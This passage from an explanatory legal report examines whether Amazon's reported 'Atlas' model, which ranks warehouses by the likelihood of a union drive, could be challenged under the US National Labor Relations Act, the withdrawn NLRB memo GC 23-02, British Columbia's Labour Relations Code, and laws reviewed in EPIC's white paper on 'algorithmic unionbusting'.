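Brightmine expects these changes in 2027, so the narrower rules still applied in late 2026. The timetable for the wider reforms is still changing, and *What’s in the Employment Rights Bill*, a tracker from the law firm Lewis Silkin, recorded new dates for several of them on 22 October 2026.

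### The American ban on surveillance

The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935 protects most private sector workers who act together over their pay and conditions, whether or not a union is involved. Employers may not interfere with, restrain or coerce them. EPIC gives examples of surveillance that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) has found unlawful. Managers watched workers through binoculars or photographed them in response to union activity. In other cases, employers posted guards where there had been none, or managers began sitting with workers during breaks when a campaign was already under way.

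These employers did something unusual that could discourage workers from organising. An employer doesn't break the law just by happening to see union activity, and it can usually continue monitoring that began before workers started to organise. Both rules help Amazon, since managers can openly read Voice of the Associate and public Reddit forums.

An employer can't direct an existing system, such as its security cameras, specifically at workers engaged in protected activity. A union could argue that Amazon did something similar when it used a board for workplace complaints to forecast union drives. Amazon would answer that it examined conditions at a building and did not target anyone. It is hard to predict which argument would win, because the rulings EPIC describes are mostly about people watching other people.

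The union would have a further argument, because the NLRA protects much more than signing union cards. It already protects two warehouse workers who discuss their pay. When 200 people upvote a colleague's complaint about pay, they may also be taking protected action together, and Atlas records such reactions. That wouldn't make counting the votes illegal, but Amazon could not argue that Atlas has nothing to do with protected activity before a union appears.

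Employers can also break the law by giving workers the impression that someone is watching their organising, even if nobody is. It would be difficult to argue that Amazon itself created that impression, because workers learned about the Atlas model from unions and journalists.

A worker who was fired would have a different kind of case. She would have to show that she had taken part in protected activity, that Amazon knew about it, and that Amazon fired her partly out of hostility to that activity. Amazon would then have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. The language of the Atlas file could help her show hostility. But Atlas scores buildings, so a low score for her warehouse wouldn't show that Amazon knew what she had done.

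The age of the file is another obstacle. Charges under the NLRA generally have to reach the board within six months of the conduct, although the period can start later if the employer concealed it. The site data are from 2024, so a union would have a stronger case with evidence that Amazon used Atlas more recently at a particular American warehouse.

### The withdrawn memo

An earlier proposal would have made such a case easier. In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then the NLRB's general counsel, issued memo GC 23-02 on electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. She wanted the board to presume that an employer had broken the law if such practices interfered with workers' right to organise. Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025) describes this as a "rebuttable presumption". To rebut it, according to EPIC, the employer would have had to show a legitimate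 business need that it couldn't meet by less intrusive means.

Even an employer that overcame the presumption would have had to tell workers what technology it was using, why, and what it did with the data. For Atlas, this disclosure requirement could have mattered more than the presumption. Amazon might have persuaded the board that it needed to forecast disruption, but it would then have had to tell workers on Staten Island that it was using their comments to do so.

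Abruzzo's successor, acting general counsel William Cowen, withdrew the memo on 14 February 2025, according to Kilpatrick's *Reshaping Federal Labor Policy*. The NLRB's official text, *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*, simply lists GC 23-02 among the memos Cowen was cancelling.

Abruzzo's memo set out what she would ask the board to decide. It was never a binding rule, so withdrawing it didn't legalise any surveillance. But the general counsel's office decides which charges go before the board, and workers can't take an ordinary unfair labour practice case to court themselves. A union complaining about Atlas in late 2026 would therefore need to persuade an office that had dropped the legal theory best suited to the union's case.

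### Unfair labour practices in British Columbia

British Columbia's Labour Relations Code prohibits employers from interfering with the formation or selection of a union. It also bars them from using threats, penalties, promises or changes in working conditions to keep employees from joining. Employers may still state facts and reasonably held opinions about their business.

A labour score doesn't threaten workers or promise them anything, so a union would probably have to argue that Atlas interferes with organising. Amazon could reply that recording a score in a spreadsheet doesn't change anything in the warehouse. At Delta, the board condemned acts that affected workers directly, such as unnecessary hiring and the campaign of calls and individual conversations. The board has never had to decide whether studying workers without their knowledge can be interference.

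Unifor's best argument would be that the score led to one of those acts. If it could show that managers sent the rapid response team to Delta because of an Atlas rating, the model would become part of the evidence of interference.

That would be difficult to show, because the Delta campaign was already public. A complaint from a quieter warehouse might be stronger. If a site moved from Tier 3 to Tier 2 because of comments about scheduling, and managers then began calling workers at home to discourage them from unionising, the timing would suggest that Atlas had prompted the calls. Unifor would also have to include Atlas in the complaint from the start to avoid another ruling like the one in May.

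### EPIC on "algorithmic unionbusting"

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published its white paper with the National Institute for Workers' Rights in July 2026, before the reports that named Atlas. EPIC argues that American law doesn't stop "algorithmic unionbusting", which it defines as using workplace technology to "identify, coerce, or oust worker organizers".

Atlas fits that definition only loosely, because it scores buildings. A shorter summary from EPIC uses a broader definition that includes using workers' data to "identify, track, and interfere with workplace organizing". Atlas comes much closer to fitting this one, because it ranks warehouses by the likelihood of a union drive.

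EPIC argues that Congress wrote the NLRA for a time when surveillance meant a foreman with a clipboard or a detective outside a union hall. Employers can now combine data from many sources without workers noticing, and federal law doesn't require them to disclose this. EPIC cites surveys of union organisers in which the share of union elections with electronic surveillance rose from 14 percent in 1999 to 32 percent in 2021. Organisers can report only what they notice or suspect, so these surveys would probably miss a system like Atlas.

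The other federal laws that EPIC examines would do little about Atlas:

- The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts the interception of messages in transit and access to stored ones. It offers workers little protection when the employer runs the service, as Amazon does with Voice of the Associate.
- The Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act requires reports when employers hire consultants to persuade workers about unions. Atlas is an internal model. EPIC says American employers spend about $1.7 billion a year on outside help to avoid unions, which gives them a reason to use their own data instead.
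- The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives workers rights when an employer buys a report about them from an outside company. EPIC suggests using it against firms that sell predictions about which workers will organise. This is an inventive idea, but it wouldn't reach a model that Amazon runs itself to score buildings.

EPIC counts 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws and says that only California's protects workers. Employees there can ask what data a company has collected about them, or appoint a union to ask for them. Employers can use the data only in ways that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for a disclosed purpose, and EPIC argues that undermining a union campaign can't be a legitimate purpose.

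Workers at Amazon's sites in San Bernardino and Riverside could use this law to ask about Atlas. Like workers in Britain, they would face the question of whether their comments still identified them when Amazon used them. EPIC's main criticism of the Californian law is that workers can't sue under it.

EPIC's claim that the law has failed is strongest on disclosure, because Americans learned about Atlas through a dispute in Canada and no federal law had required Amazon to tell them. The claim is weaker on retaliation, because the NLRA already prohibits Amazon from firing someone for organising, whatever technology it uses. EPIC answers that a worker who doesn't know about the surveillance will struggle to prove why she lost her job.

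EPIC wants the NLRB to presume that the most intrusive monitoring, such as continuous audio recording in break rooms, is illegal. It also wants the board to treat management by algorithm as a violation in itself where it is so pervasive that workers can't realistically organise, and to require employers to disclose their surveillance.

Atlas probably wouldn't be among the most intrusive systems, and it doesn't set the pace of anyone's work. EPIC would presume that less intrusive monitoring is lawful if the employer had a legitimate business purpose and workers couldn't show that the employer adopted or used it to deter them from acting together. Newman's point about the word "better" would be useful evidence under that test. The disclosure rule would affect Atlas most directly, since Amazon would have to reveal how it used workers' comments even if no one had proved wrongdoing.

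EPIC concedes that the board is unlikely to be ambitious under President Trump and that a later administration could reverse any progress. It also asks Congress to pass the No Robot Bosses Act, the Stop Spying Bosses Act and the PRO Act, a broader bill to strengthen the right to organise. None of the three was law when EPIC published its paper.
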